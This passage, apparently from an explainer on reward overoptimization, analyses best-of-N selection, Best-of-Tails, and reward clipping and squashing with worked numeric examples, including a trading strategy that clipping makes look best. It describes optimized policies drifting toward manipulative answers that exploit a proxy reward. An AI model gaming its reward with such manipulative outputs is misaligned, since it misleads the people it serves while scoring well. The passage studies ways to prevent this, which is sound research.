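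The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Hsu and colleagues tested the rules with three language models and four reward models, varying N from 1 to 1,024. The tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. Best-of-N and its exponential version typically became less accurate at large N while the proxy reward continued to rise. The pessimistic rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails did better than all of them in some settings, such as Mistral-7B with a Gemma reward model on MATH, and matched the better of the simple rules in others. The pattern was similar on open-ended instructions, although another reward model judged those responses.

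These results do not show that the tail index is responsible. Because κ₀ is the median, a typical prompt gets an α of 1.5, halfway between the two simple rules. A fixed α of 1.5 for every prompt might do as well, but the published comparisons do not include one. Gui and colleagues also found that the width of the score tail did not predict harmful selection, which is another reason for doubt. The tail index estimate is also noisy, with a relative standard error of about 1/√K, or 38% for 50 answers and 18% for 1,024.

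### What clipping removes

Clipping replaces every reward above a chosen level with that level. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, manipulative answers had a reward of 20 and made up nearly all of the output at β = 0.25, so average utility fell almost to zero. Good answers had a reward and utility of 10. If the developer clips rewards at 10, manipulative and good answers get the same reward, so tilting preserves their base ratio of e³⁰ to 1 in favour of good answers. Average utility then stays near 10 however small β becomes.

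Clipping works here because good answers are far more common than manipulative ones. It gives every text above the clipping level the same reward, much like a pass-or-fail check. If most of those texts were manipulative, the optimal policy would give mostly manipulative answers, as in the case with 9% true passes.

Squashing rewards with a smooth function such as the logistic 1/(1 + e^(−U)) has a similar effect at practical values of β but does not create exact ties. In the same example, the squashed rewards of the good and manipulative answers differ by 0.000045, so the manipulative answer overtakes the good ones when β falls below about 0.0000015. Squashing preserves the ranking, so best-of-N would still choose the manipulative answer whenever it appeared in the sample.

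The developer has to squash each text's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues warn against squashing the average instead, because a few extreme texts can still raise the average. With the Pareto reward cut off at a million, a policy can raise its average from 1.5 to 11.5 at a KL divergence of 0.00029 nats. The logistic function of that average rises from 0.82 to 0.99999, so better answers would then add almost nothing. If the developer squashes each reward first, the top text, which has 41 nats of surprisal, gains only about 0.2.

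*LongR* (2026) trains models to reason over long documents with a reward that cannot exceed 1 but has no minimum. Clipping the reward at −1 raised the overall score on a benchmark from 36.23 to 36.98, with small gains on all five subsets. This suggests that removing extreme penalties does little harm in this setting, but the experiment did not test extremely high rewards.

### When extreme rewards are real

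Clipping has a drawback when true utility itself takes extreme values. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping the profits of the stock-trading agent mentioned earlier removes its incentive to consider huge gains and losses. The following example, which is not theirs, clips each day's profit to between −1 and 1.

| Strategy | True average profit per day | Average clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
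| Gains 0.5 every day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gains 1 on 99% of days, loses 1,000 on 1% | −9.0 | 0.98 |
| Loses 0.1 on 99% of days, gains 1,000 on 1% | 9.9 | −0.09 |

Clipping reverses the ranking exactly. Training would choose the ruinous strategy, even though the developer measured every profit correctly before clipping it.

Kwa and colleagues contrast this with Atari video games, where researchers commonly clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. They suggest that clipping can be harmless when the reward was not the true goal. Clipping at a high level may also be safe if the developer knows that no honest answer could score above it, as when hardware limits the speed of a program. In stock trading, no such level separates real gains from false ones.

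Clipping can also mislead a researcher who judges the tail of the error from the tail of the reward. On a day when the second strategy loses 1,000, utility is −1,000 and the clipped reward is −1, so the error is +999. If losses follow a power law, the error has a heavy upper tail even though the reward stays between −1 and 1. Clipping a heavy-tailed utility always makes the heavy tails of utility and error cancel in this way, although Kwa and colleagues considered such cancellation unusual.
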